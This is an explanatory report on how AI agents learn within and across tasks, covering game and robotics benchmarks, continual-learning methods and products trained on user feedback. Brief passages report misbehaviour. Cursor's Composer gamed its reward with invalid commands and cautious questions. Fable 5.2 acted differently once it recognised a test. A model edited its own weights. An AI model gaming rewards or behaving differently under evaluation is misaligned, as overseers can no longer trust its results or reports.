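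| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving the model's reasoning between moves raised its scores far more than increasing the amount of reasoning. With the standard harness, the model was like Patel's saxophone students, who had only written instructions from whoever came before them. The higher scores are fairer to compare with people's, because the human players also remembered their thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

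In the run with the maximum setting and preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could finish.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each click controlled, and the order of steps to take. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the player's position and direction and shows that it was carrying nothing. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict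 the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. The earlier models had mostly not checked their theories against the evidence in this way.

Some features of the test favour the model. The score counts actions but not thinking, so a system is not penalised for reasoning at length before each move. The human players earned money for finishing games, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to think hard before pressing a key. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

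These factors may inflate Astra's advantage in efficiency, but they don't explain how it finished games that earlier models could not. Because the games are private, Astra can't simply have memorised them, though it could have practised on similar ones. Such practice would probably have to explain more than one company's results, because thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness and 97.7% with its provider's.

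ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. Chollet and others reviewed its analysis before publication. ARC Prize had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

The result strongly supports the view that broad training can produce a fast learner. Astra's weights did not change during the games, so everything it learned about each game was in its input. The result also counts against Sutton's demand that learning should change the weights, at least for tasks short enough to fit in the input.

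### Learning over repeated attempts

In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees each game once. Professionals usually do similar work many times, and their employers expect them to improve. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such improvement with 20 new text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. Players attempt most of the games five times and the five hardest ten times. Half the games stay the same between attempts, while the others change their characters, objects or layout but keep the same rules.

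The models' weights stayed fixed, so the models could improve only through what the harness kept from earlier attempts. When Claude Opus 5 kept nothing, its scores fell slightly over successive attempts. When it kept complete records, its scores rose by about three points per attempt. This shows that the improvement came from experience with the games rather than chance.

Li and colleagues also recruited college students, 21 to 30 for each game, who were not allowed to use AI or write code. All scores are percentages of a reference score for each game, usually the best possible one. The hardest games count for more in the averages.

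| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| All humans | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used OpenCode, a harness that works with models from many companies. Opus 5.5 had a higher average than the best humans but a lower peak. The harness mattered here too. Opus 5 peaked at 74.5 with OpenCode and at 81.8 with Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models.

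Li and colleagues conclude that top human players outperform the best agents, but this conclusion depends heavily on how they chose the humans. Their "best human" score uses the highest peak reached by any student in each game, so the figure of 84.3 may combine results from 20 different people, whereas a model's figure is its average peak across three runs.

Suppose 25 equally able people play a game in which luck alone decides each person's peak score, anywhere from 0 to 100. Their average peak will be about 50, but the highest of the 25 will average 96, so picking the winner after the game overstates the players' ability. Some of the students were surely better than others, so luck can't explain the whole difference between 43.6 and 84.3, but these figures don't show how much it does explain. Comparing the models with all the students may instead understate human ability, because some students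 may not have tried very hard. It would be fairer to identify the best players from some of the games and compare them with the models on the rest.

### Why agents stopped exploring

The recordings show a weakness that doesn't depend on the choice of human players. In a game about combining ingredients to make valuable gems, one agent based on Claude Opus 5 rewrote its own instructions after each attempt. When it tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag, it rewrote them to forbid all fusions of gems at that level or the next, including some that would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. Another agent made a similar mistake later in the game and settled for 426.

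The first agent wrongly turned a single failure into a general rule. Once the rule was in its instructions, the agent stopped making the attempts that could have disproved it. A complete record of the failed fusion would at least have shown how little evidence supported the rule. With Moonshot's Kimi K3, complete records produced better scores than any method that condensed experience into lessons. With Claude Opus 5, however, some of those methods reached higher peak scores than complete records, so condensing experience isn't always a mistake.

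Li and colleagues also compared how much the players varied their actions. In the games that stayed the same, consecutive attempts had a similarity of 0.54 for the top three humans and 0.66 for agents based on Opus 5, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, the humans reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time and the agents 22%. The second comparison is weak evidence because it includes only 39 drops by humans, and people chosen for their high peak scores are bound to include many who reached new personal bests.

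People also stopped exploring. In a game about predicting the outputs of a hidden machine, one of the two top students ran 40 tests on the first attempt and none on the last. Successful agents wrote programs to infer the machine's rules and check whether any other rules would also fit. Agents may therefore be more persistent than people when the work is tedious, and less willing to give up a method that already has some success.

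Some agents learned a rule but failed to plan with it. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent based on Opus 5 had learned which guests could not sleep in which rooms, but it gave each guest the first suitable room and left no safe room for the last guest. On its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

The changing games test Hatano and Inagaki's distinction between routine and adaptive experts. One game asks the player to choose dishes for a king with hidden tastes. GPT-5 Mini, a small model, kept serving whatever came first on the menu, although the menu changed and the king had rejected some of those dishes. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness didn't matter to him. When the details changed between attempts, Claude Sonnet 5's gain per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while the stronger Opus 5's fell only from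 4.1 to 3.5. The better models therefore learned more of the underlying rule and fewer details specific to one attempt.

### General models and physical work

Hubert Dreyfus thought that practical skill required a humanlike body, so controlling a robot is a harder test of broad training than playing a game on a screen. Until recently, general models were bad at controlling robots. In July 2026 Anthropic tested them on a standard set of robot-arm tasks, and the best one succeeded 5.5% of the time, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A model built for robots scored 86%.

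Two months later, GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions for a robot's gripper. Robocurve, an independent tester, found that the success rate for placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", with Fable 5.2 controlling physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Anthropic's video shows robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture of a robot. The video doesn't show how often the model failed, and the model may have read a great deal about these tasks even without explicit training on them.

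Anthropic also reported a result on RoboDojo, a public test in which an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. It did better than the other general models run with the same harness and than most systems built specifically for robots.

However, RoboDojo combines very different kinds of skill. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined Astra's earlier first-place result and found that Astra excelled at tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models did better. If a few more of the 42 tasks had required precision, Astra might not have come first.

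Another test, by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is closer to learning a job. Each of nine general models could practise a task five times with a simulated humanoid robot and save instructions for itself. The test then changed the layout of the room, the lighting and other details. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100 and Fable 5.2 second with 57.5. All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without moving any. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

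Better software around the model can remove some of these limits. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. At first it succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let it send several commands without waiting for a new response to each, it succeeded in all ten and typically took four minutes.

Robotics is improving quickly from a low level. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months, but most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, written after a visit to the main robot-learning conference in November, takes the view that general-purpose robots are still a long way off.

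These results suggest that a machine can learn what to do with objects largely from text and images, without a human body, but that precise handling still benefits from physical practice. A new setting can also reveal an unexpected weakness. One company's robot walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on an unusually rough carpet, so the engineers bought many carpets.

### How far games stand in for professional work

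ARC Prize argues that the games test abilities that agents need at work. An agent in an office will encounter unfamiliar websites, internal tools and forms, and will have to develop a theory of how each one works, test it and correct it. An agent that made the earlier models' mistakes might fill in one form correctly for the wrong reason, and would then probably get the next one wrong. Astra's success is therefore good evidence that current models can learn an unfamiliar tool quickly if the harness preserves their reasoning.

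But the games, like the checkable tasks that developers use in training, almost perfectly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning. Experiments in a game also carry almost no risk. A player can press a key just to find out what it does, while a doctor cannot prescribe a drug for that reason. An agent trained to explore by trying things might need to learn when it shouldn't experiment.

The designers have also defined success in every game, but many professionals have to decide for themselves what counts as good work. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* separates exercises, where the solver already knows which technique to use, from problems, where finding the right approach is most of the work. ARC-AGI-3 poses problems in this sense, but a researcher must also judge which problems are worth the effort. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive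 reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) contrasts Astra's result with a study that gave AI agents six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. The agents could review the literature, run experiments and write papers, but they kept pursuing weak ideas and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The reviewers rejected their papers.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. thezvi quotes a report by Andon Labs on Fable 5.2's poor results in a simulated vending-machine business. The model identified the test and treated customers' complaints and suppliers' failures as possible traps. It placed small orders and paid 40% more for its stock. This caution was reasonable in a simulation, but it makes the results a poor guide to how the model would run a real business.

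The largest difference between these tests and a practitioner's experience is time. People spent a median of 7.4 minutes on each attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game, and even the hardest games in Learn2Play Bench allow only ten attempts. A practitioner learns from thousands of cases over many years, during which the rules may change. Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents improve over a series of jobs, comes closer, but it also covers far less than a career.

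## How a deployed model could keep what it learns

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but everything it learned was in its input. To build up experience over years, a system has to store what it learns somewhere that outlasts the session. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on series of related jobs, gives a general rule for how this can happen:

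**(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)**

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for everything the harness stores outside them, and *e* for new experience, such as a record of the agent's actions and the feedback it received. The update procedure *U* uses all three to produce new weights, new stored material or both. If the weights are frozen, θₙ₊₁ equals θₙ and only *s* can change.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent learns that one client's fiscal year starts in February. The harness could save a note for the agent to read before its next job for that client, which changes *s*. Or a training program could adjust the model until it gets the dates right without a note, which changes θ. A person can easily check or delete the note, but it only helps if the agent finds it. A trained model wouldn't need the note, but the training might also change how it treats other clients' fiscal years.

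### Storage outside the weights

The simplest method is to save every message, action and result, and put the whole record back into the model's input. This loses nothing, but the input grows with every job. Dan Biderman co-founded Engram, a company that trains models on its customers' documents. He expects people to generate tens of millions of tokens a day soon. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, he argues that rereading so much would be expensive and confuse the model.

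Patel's figures for Llama 3 70B make full histories look even less practical. The model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens:

**1.12 trillion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token**

The model stores 320 kilobytes of working data for each token of its input, which is about 2.6 million bits, or 35 million times as much.

This comparison leaves out how little of the working data is new information. Seventeen bits are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, the size of Llama 3's. The rest of the data stored for each token consists of intermediate results that the model can recalculate from the text. The terabyte of working data for an employee's six months, or about three million tokens, would shrink to about six megabytes if stored as text. The history therefore takes little space to keep, and the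 heavy use of computing resources comes from processing it again or holding the results in fast memory.

The 0.075 bits is also an average over a huge amount of text, much of it repetitive, and it doesn't limit what training can store about one job. If a developer added 100 megabytes of new weights for those three million tokens, the model would have about 270 bits of room per token. Getting the training to store the right things in those weights is the harder problem.

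The harness can shorten the history by keeping only notes that the model writes after each job. This loses whatever the model leaves out, such as the reason for an improvement that Claude Code later undid. The notes can also preserve a mistake, as when an agent in the gem game wrote itself a rule against fusing gems.

The harness can also keep many notes and retrieve only those that seem relevant to the current job. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* demonstrates this with an agent that answers questions about a shop's sales:

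1. A user asks how many orders the shop had in 2025. The agent answers 11,450, but the right answer is 10,891 because the rest were tests. The user comments that the number looks too high.
2. A language model reads the comment and the record of what the agent did. It suspects test orders and drafts a question for the person responsible for the data.
3. That person confirms that orders marked "internal" are tests, and the software stores this as a rule.
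4. Another user asks about the first half of 2026. The software finds the rule and adds it to the agent's input, and the agent correctly answers 5,451 instead of 5,734.

Snowflake sells this software and ran the demonstration on made-up data. The second question also closely resembled the first, which made the rule easy to find. A search might not find a client's complaint about a blunt email when the agent drafts a contract for the same client a year later. Biderman adds that some knowledge, such as a company's priorities, may not be in any one document.

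An agent can also store a skill, meaning a procedure or program it can reuse. For example, after failing to submit an expense claim, it might correct the steps and save them. It then doesn't have to work them out again, but the saved steps may not include the reasons behind them. If the company later changes its form, the agent may follow the old steps without detecting that they no longer apply.

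### How new training damages a model

Training a deployed model on new information damages its existing abilities, because different abilities share the same weights. Researchers described this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, as early as 1989. Storing the new information outside the weights avoids it.

Suppose a model predicts the length of a hospital appointment by adding two weights, one for a consultation and one for a scan. It first trains on appointments that include both, which take 60 minutes, and settles on 30 minutes for each. It then trains on appointments with only a consultation, which take 40 minutes, so its consultation weight rises to 40. The model now predicts 70 minutes for an appointment with both. Weights of 40 and 20 would have fit both sets of appointments, but the new examples included no scans, so the scan weight stayed at 30.

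If the second round of training had included some of the original appointments, it would have found 40 and 20. Researchers call this replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. Training in very small steps also helps but takes much longer, and replay lets developers use larger steps without much forgetting.

A language model can write its own replay examples. The developers of Jupiter-N, a model based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, combined some of the original training data with new answers from the unmodified model. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), this let them choose which abilities to protect, such as chat and reasoning. But a developer may overlook a rarely used ability.

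Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, a problem called **loss of plasticity**. One cause is that some units stop responding, which leaves the network with fewer to learn with. If a unit outputs zero for every input, slightly changing its incoming weights doesn't affect the loss, so ordinary training never revives it.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of work that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, found severe loss of plasticity in networks that learned thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence. The researchers, who include Sutton, proposed **continual backpropagation**, which adjusts the weights in the usual way but also keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. This maintained the networks' ability to learn throughout the experiments.

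Continual backpropagation doesn't prevent forgetting, however. It resets units that contribute little to the network's current work, and those units may hold information about rare cases. The experiments also used networks trained on long series of tasks from the start, so they don't show how soon a large pretrained language model would begin to lose its ability to learn.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

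The training method affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. When the two methods produced similar scores on the new task, the model kept more of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

To find out why, they trained a very small network to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For the digit task, the network could name any even digit when shown an even one, or any odd digit when shown an odd one, so "0" was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on the digit task alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

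The amount of forgetting depended on how much the network's answers about digits had changed. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where *p* is the probability of an answer before the extra training and *q* is its probability afterwards:

**KL divergence = sum over all answers of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)**

Suppose the network is given a 4 and outputs "4" 60% of the time, "0" 20% and "7" 20%. After one kind of training, the figures are 79%, 20% and 1%, and after another they are 1%, 98% and 1%. Both versions output an even digit, and so are correct, 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second. SFT would produce the second if its examples labeled every even digit "0". Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers the network already produces, so it tends to lead to a result like the first.

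This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers used SFT to train the small network on the correct answers that required the least change, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers used in training, and SFT can have the same advantage.

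Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. They tested models with up to eight billion weights, and safety was among the abilities they checked. They traced the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself produces as it trains. SFT did not match reinforcement learning when it used answers only from the original model. But generating new answers at the start of each pass through the training questions greatly reduced forgetting, and took less computation than generating them at every step.

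Reinforcement learning may be slower than SFT at learning new tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, the groups of components that carry out particular computations inside a model. In a model with three billion weights, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did but learned the new task more slowly. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which much professional work doesn't supply.

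### Training a model to match itself

On-policy self-distillation tries to get the benefit of on-policy data without a reward. It relies on the fact that a model often does a job better with helpful information in its input. Suppose an agent has spent a session learning how a law firm writes to its clients. The training would then work as follows:

1. The student, which is the model without the session's context, starts a new letter.
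2. The teacher, which is the same model with that context, reads the student's letter and calculates its own probabilities for each next token.
3. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The program repeats this with other letters, until the student writes much as the teacher would but without needing the context.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general formula for this training, which in words is:

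**loss = sum over tokens of the difference between the teacher's probabilities (given the task, the context and the text so far) and the student's (given the task and the text so far)**

The difference can be measured as a KL divergence. Because the teacher scores every token, the student gets much more detailed feedback than it would from a single reward at the end. Patel adds in his essay for Dwarkesh Podcast that this suits learning on the job better than training a model to reproduce a transcript of its work, including the unimportant details.

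Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill while keeping the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its performance on each skill fell soon after training moved to the next.

They also tested whether a model could learn new facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its pretraining. Some questions asked for the facts directly, and others required the model to use them indirectly, for example by naming the countries that needed international aid that year.

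| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged, correct article in the input | 91% | 100% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Further training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as giving the model the right article, which is a strong result for knowledge stored in the weights. The last row shows how little a model may learn from simply training on a company's documents. But teaching the model the facts took a lot of text and computing. The questions and answers for SFT were about five times as long as the articles, and self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computing as SFT and took about four times as long.

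How well self-distillation works depends on how well the teacher learns from its input. A model with three billion weights was poor at this, and self-distillation did worse than SFT, but with 14 billion weights it did seven points better. The student also sometimes picked up phrases like "Based on the text" even though it had been given no text. More seriously, if a teacher drew the wrong lesson from a session, the student would learn the mistake too, and nobody could find it by reading a note because it would be stored in the weights.

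Later results are less favourable. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared many versions of the method in 1,200 training runs. SFT still learned the most on most tasks, although self-distillation usually retained more for the same amount of learning. When a task, such as arithmetic in base nine, contradicted the model's habits, the student learned much more from answers written by the teacher than from its own. Its own answers followed the old habit, so the teacher had less chance to correct them. This matters for work because an employer's conventions often contradict common practice.

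Patel also describes a more speculative method called dreaming, in which a model would build a simulation of its job and practise in it between sessions. An earlier program, EfficientZero, could probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after two hours of play, because it played dozens of imagined games for each real step. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

### Networks with fast and slow parts

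People don't usually lose one skill when they learn another. One explanation is that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the cortex changes gradually. Google researchers have tried to build a similar division into neural networks. Their Titans design adds a small memory network whose weights change in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed.

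*Nested Learning* (2025) extends this idea to a range of speeds. Some layers of the network update quickly in response to new information, and others change slowly to protect older knowledge. Hope, a model Google built this way, did better than standard transformers on several tests.

But the tests did not show whether Hope could learn new skills in real work, and its largest version had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He said people still have to prepare the data, and that when several parts learn at once, it is hard to know which one caused an error. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that his method would be enough on its own.

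A model might also edit its weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that changed some of them, without access to training tools, after analyzing its results on practice problems. Its best edit raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as experience does.

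### Products that learn from their users

Cursor's model for suggesting edits, called Tab, is the best-documented example of training after release. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how it learns when to make a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and zero if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then:

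**expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*)**

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance of success is lower. Cursor took 1.5 to two hours to release a new version to users and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer bad ones.

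Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison tested on users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest given that each cycle draws on billions of tokens of use.

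Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model gave an invalid command, so the model began avoiding penalties by giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

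Cursor pools feedback from all its users, so a new version improves at general programming more than it adapts to any one company. Engram is trying to adapt models to individual companies by training a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each team. It is working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. Biderman, who has a commercial interest in the product, says such a model can use 100 tokens to answer some questions that would take a leading model 100,000.

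Trajectory, another start-up, also trains models on its customers' feedback. AI Engineer says the company has adapted a form of self-distillation to learn from records that an older version of the model produced, which makes ordinary product data easier to use. MediaPost reports that Trajectory retrains models weekly but wants to update them hourly or after every interaction. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory has since opened its platform to the public, and its founders say people keep control of the training.

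### Problems with a model that changes in use

Privacy is harder to protect once information is in the weights. If a law firm's model trained on a confidential merger, it might reveal details to a lawyer who works for the rival bidder. A separate adapter for each client would reduce this risk, but information could still leak within a team if only some members are allowed to see salaries. Deletion is also difficult, because removing one document's influence from the weights may mean going back to an older version and training again without it, whereas a harness can erase a file.

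Jessy Lin, Engram's other founder, also points out that two companies may want the same task done in conflicting ways. A shared model that learned from both might satisfy neither, unless it could identify which one it was working for. Separate models avoid the conflict, but each has less data to learn from, and a mistake that one customer corrects may persist in the others' models.

Even a single customer could get a different answer to the same question a week later. An auditor who wants to know why a model approved a payment in March would need the weights from March, so the company would have to keep every version it used.

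Safety testing is the most serious difficulty. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Cursor runs automatic tests before releasing each version of Composer, and these tests can catch failures its engineers have anticipated. But if outside experts needed two weeks to examine a model, a company that released a version every five hours would replace it 67 times before they finished.

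An update could cause the same kind of hidden misalignment as narrow fine-tuning. Users could also deliberately teach a model to behave badly, for example by rewarding offensive answers.

Freezing the weights doesn't remove these risks entirely, because a false or malicious note can also change what an agent does. But a person can read the note, delete it and test the agent again with the same model. The researchers whose model edited its own weights want a person to approve each new version. Such approval is practical for a company that retrains weekly, but not for one that updates its model after every interaction.

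## Whether agents improve over a series of jobs

A way of storing experience is worth its risks only if it improves the agent's work. Ordinary test scores can't show whether it does, because a strong model may do its tenth job well without having learned anything from the first nine.

### Separating learning from ability

Suppose two agents each assign accounting codes to ten batches of invoices. The first gets 90% of the codes right in every batch, while the second starts at 40% and reaches 70%. The first has the higher total, but only the second has improved. Even then, a rising score doesn't always show improvement, since the later batches may have been easier.

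In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) address both problems by running each system through the same series of jobs twice. In one run, the system keeps what it learned from earlier jobs. In the other, the researchers reset it before every job. The difference between the two scores is the **gain**. The model's general ability and the difficulty of each job affect both runs, so they largely cancel out.

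Some tasks leave more room for improvement than others, so the researchers divide the gain by that room:

**normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)**

For example, Claude Code running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 on questions about a database when it started fresh each time, and 0.551 when it kept its experience. The maximum was 1, so its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44%.

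Gain can also mislead when considered without the score. In a task about predicting patients' survival, the system with the largest gain still had the lowest score of the 12 tested, because it had done so badly without experience.

Researchers can't measure how much a system gains from earlier jobs by combining questions from existing tests into a series. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a talk about the project, Parth Asawa points out that solving one competition mathematics problem does little to help with the next. His team therefore built each series around hidden patterns that a system could discover only by doing the jobs.

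### Six kinds of work

The benchmark has 301 jobs in six series:

- **Software:** fix 19 bugs in two open-source projects in as few steps as possible.
- **Radio monitoring:** work out from 90 scans which frequencies are in use, although transmitters can fall silent for long periods.
- **Medical statistics:** predict survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease, using 20 sets of records from five studies that measured different things.
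- **Databases:** answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database.
- **Poker:** play 120 hands against three types of opponent with fixed habits.
- **Sales:** make 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer with three shops.

The database task is loosely modelled on a data engineer's first weeks in a job. The database lists Amazon products and reviews under abbreviated names, and its conventions are inconsistent. For instance, electronics prices are in cents, while all other prices are in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 queries before it answers a question. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero, so an agent that remembers the conventions can score higher by running fewer queries.

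After question 20, the researchers change the database. Among other things, they add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place. A previously correct query still runs but now returns outdated prices. The agent knows that the database has changed and finds out when its answers are wrong, but it has to work out which parts of its knowledge still hold.

### Plain history against purpose-built memory

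Asawa and colleagues tested several ways of storing experience outside a model's weights. The table shows the normalised gain, averaged over the six series, for the two models they tested most widely.

| What the system kept | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete history in the input | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| History that a coding harness shortened (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
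| Memories that software extracted and retrieved (Mem0) | Not tested | 20.2% |
| Notes that the model wrote for itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| A playbook revised after each job (ACE) | Not tested | 8.6% |

The best system captured about a quarter of the available gain by keeping its complete history. The playbook method cost more than three times as much to run as keeping GPT-5.4's complete history and gained less than half as much. Asawa suggests that a model may become too confident in its own notes, making them hard to correct when new information arrives, but he calls this an open question.

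Plain history did best on average, but the best method depended on the work, so the researchers' conclusion that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems is too broad. Mem0 matched plain history on gain, although its scores were lower. In the database task, Claude Code gained 43.6%, well above the 25% that the same model gained from its complete history.

Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it, so the margins of error don't account for luck in the single run without experience. In poker, GPT-5.4 with no memory won between 65 and 142 big blinds (the standard unit of betting), depending on the harness.

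Some of the gain also comes from record-keeping more than learning. In the radio task, an agent can use a list of earlier sightings to account for a transmitter that has gone quiet, which the current scan alone wouldn't reveal. With its complete history, GPT-5.4 raised its average score on this task from 0.22 to 0.51. An employer would value that improvement, but a spreadsheet of past sightings could provide much of it.

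### When experience makes an agent worse

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early in a series and keep it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The agent in the gem game made the same mistake when it banned all fusions after one failure. In the database task, the problem is worse after the migration because beliefs that were correct for 20 questions become wrong.

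Agents also made the opposite mistake and overreacted to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent concluded that its sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York was too high, so it forecast about 230 sales in each of the next five years. A year later it concluded that this was too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. Asawa thinks a person whose forecasts had been too high and then too low would try something in between.

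Another agent had useful notes but didn't apply them. Before its 15th set of patient records, it had seen studies that measured family history, education and other risk factors. The 15th set lacked those measurements, and the agent concluded that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema". It gave all 28 the same survival estimates and scored close to zero.

The survival task produced the least learning of the six tasks. It was also the one in which agents received no score between jobs, so it was poorly suited to building skill by Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Poker met those conditions much better, since each opponent kept the same habits and the results came immediately. Yet five of the 12 systems won less with experience than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds when it played each hand with no memory of earlier ones, and 115 when it kept notes.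 The opponent was replaced four times during the series, so the model may have applied its notes about one opponent to the next.

### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, covers a much wider range of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 roles, from accountants to chip engineers. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next.

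In one series of jobs, a company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent must first find out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then measures a fault in one of the chip's counters, adapts the fixes to the old design, and checks the result for security problems. Finally, it writes a notice for customers who have already bought the chips. Each job after the first draws on earlier findings.

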